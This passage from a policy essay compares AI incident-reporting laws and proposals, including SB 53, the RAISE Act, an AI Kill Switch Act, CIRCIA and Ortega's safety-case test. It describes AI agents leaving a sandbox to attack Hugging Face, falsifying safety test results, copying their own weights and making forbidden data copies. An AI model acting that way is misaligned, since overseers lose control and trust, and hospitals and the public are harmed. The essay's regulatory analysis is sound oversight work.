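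The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could be a serious weakness because, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, but OpenAI could reply that they were still working on the task it had set them. SB 53's exclusion is narrower because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior in question.

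The bill's draft text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably wrote the testing exclusion without this kind of case in mind. The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI identified its agents, and SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) describes it as a response to the OpenAI incident.

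| Event | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Needs death or bodily injury, unless a catastrophic risk materializes | No injury needed, but evidence of increased risk | No injury needed |
| Deceiving the developer | No injury needed, but materially increased catastrophic risk | Not named; could be a failure of controls | No injury needed for concealment from monitoring |
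| Model gains access to its own weights | Needs death or bodily injury and a lack of authorization | No injury needed for an "escape" of weights | No injury needed, but a lack of authorization |
| Developer's deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 72 hours | 15 days |

### Reporting whatever weakens a safety claim

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", even if the event involves no intruder or injury. The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier AI system to the public. It would be a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to national security, made up of specific claims, each supported by evidence such as test results. Afterwards, the developer would have to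 report any such event within 24 hours of discovering it.

Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards are robust against prompts designed to bypass them. Someone then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The event is reportable even if no employee clicks a link, because it shows that the claim was wrong. The agency could then examine the model, look for the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its procedures.

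The proposal avoids the authorization question because it compares the event with what the developer said about its model. If the developer claimed that the model would not tamper with its own safety tests, tampering weakens that claim whether the model used a stolen password or an account that a researcher had set up for it. The question could return if a developer carelessly promised that a model "takes no unauthorized actions", because "unauthorized" could then have any of the three meanings.

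Ortega takes the idea of reporting precursors from industries where an accident could kill thousands. In 2024 an American nuclear utility notified its regulator because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor was about to melt down. He also compares his test with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. He argues that a developer's staff would struggle to apply that phrase quickly, especially without an expert on the threatened system to consult. Comparing an event with a written claim should be easier, although he concedes some cases will remain difficult.

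Ortega acknowledges that a developer can reduce its duties under the scheme by making fewer claims. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. His proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would not cover misuse of an unreleased model inside the developer. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The events at OpenAI in 2026 are a good reason to require them.

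### Three ways to redraft a definition

These laws and proposals suggest that a statute like CIRCIA could be fixed by dropping the requirement that the actor lacked authority, adding policy violations to the definition, or naming the AI event explicitly. The forbidden copy and the misuse inside the developer are good tests of these changes because in both, the agent can do all the harm with access it was given.

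If Congress deleted "without lawful authority" from CIRCIA's definition, the law would define an incident by its effect, much as NIS2 does. The hospital whose agent made the forbidden copy could no longer argue that the agent's credentials made the transfer lawful. At the AI company, falsified safety results would be a loss of integrity regardless of the agent's permissions. The hospital would have to report its loss of confidentiality, and the company its loss of integrity, only if the loss was substantial.

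This remedy needs an exception for harm that the owner intended. Without one, a hospital that erased a retired server would count as having suffered a loss of data. The European Commission's exemption for the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance is a reasonable model. It would not exempt leaked records or falsified tests, because nobody plans for an agent to cause them.

A policy limb would cover the forbidden copy from the first file, provided that the hospital's instruction implemented a written policy. It would also cover an agent that falsified test results or copied weights in breach of the AI company's rules, even if the loss was too small or too hard to measure to meet a harm test. The usual objection is that a company could avoid incidents under this limb by having no rules.

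SB 53 partly resolves that objection for the largest AI developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties" and how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A new reporting law could treat an agent's breach of these commitments as an incident. Hospitals have no equivalent framework for AI agents, so the objection still holds for them unless a legislature requires one.

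Laws that specifically name AI events vary widely in what they cover, depending on their wording. The forbidden copy falls outside SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act because the hospital isn't a frontier developer and the copy injures nobody. It might be a loss-of-control scenario under the AI Kill Switch Act, which mentions systems that act against an operator's instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure. Even then, the hospital would not have to report it. That duty would fall on a developer with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology, and the developer might never see the hospital's logs.

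The same remedy works better when the incident happens inside the developer's own company. An agent that falsifies safety results to escape its developer's controls closely fits the deception provision of SB 53, and the company that must report the incident also has the evidence. The laws fit less well when an agent copies its own weights. SB 53 requires an injury, and the AI Kill Switch Act refers to a system that gains access to its own weights "without such authorization", so a developer could again argue that the agent's valid credentials authorized the access. A drafter who wants to cover this event should describe the copying itself and omit that phrase.

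Naming the AI event also creates a practical problem, because an organization has to know that an AI was responsible before it knows that it has something to report. A hospital that finds its records on an outside server may need days to learn whether an agent, an employee or a thief put them there. If the definition dropped the authority element, the hospital could report the leak at once and explain the cause later. Dropping that element is therefore the better remedy for organizations that use AI agents, while a named event is more useful for the companies that build them.

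### Too many reports

The main objection to all three remedies is that they would flood agencies with reports of outages and minor errors. Businesses have made this complaint about nearly every reporting rule, including at CISA's town halls on CIRCIA. The banking agencies received 35 comments on their proposal. A majority supported prompt notice of significant incidents, but most thought the definitions were too broad. One commenter wanted the agencies to say that outages under 48 hours would not require notice. Reporting takes staff away from repairs, and an agency that receives thousands of trivial notices may overlook a serious one.

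Defenders of a broad definition can reply that a separate reporting threshold can screen out minor incidents. When commenters warned of over-reporting, the SEC answered that its definition was "not self-executing", because a company must disclose only incidents that affect it materially. The banking rule likewise counts any actual harm as an incident but requires notice only of serious disruption. Under either rule, a wrongly deleted spreadsheet can be an incident that doesn't have to be reported.

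That reply is convincing for outages and ordinary mistakes. A threshold based on customers, hours or dollars can exclude a ten-minute failure without using the word "unauthorized". The organization still has to assess each event before discarding it, but a competent security team does much of that work anyway.

Thresholds work less well for an agent that deliberately evades its limits. Its first attempt may expose one file or change one test result, and any threshold based on damage would exclude it. The size of that loss is a poor guide to what the agent might do with more access. Ortega's test handles this better because it filters by relevance. Even a harmless event is reportable if it undermines a claim about the model's safety, while an outage that has no bearing on any such claim is not reportable, however expensive it is.

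Agencies could also collect reports of minor events less often. Under SB 53, large frontier developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A similar summary of small breaches by AI agents would let officials notice if the same model repeatedly got around its restrictions, without requiring an urgent report each time.
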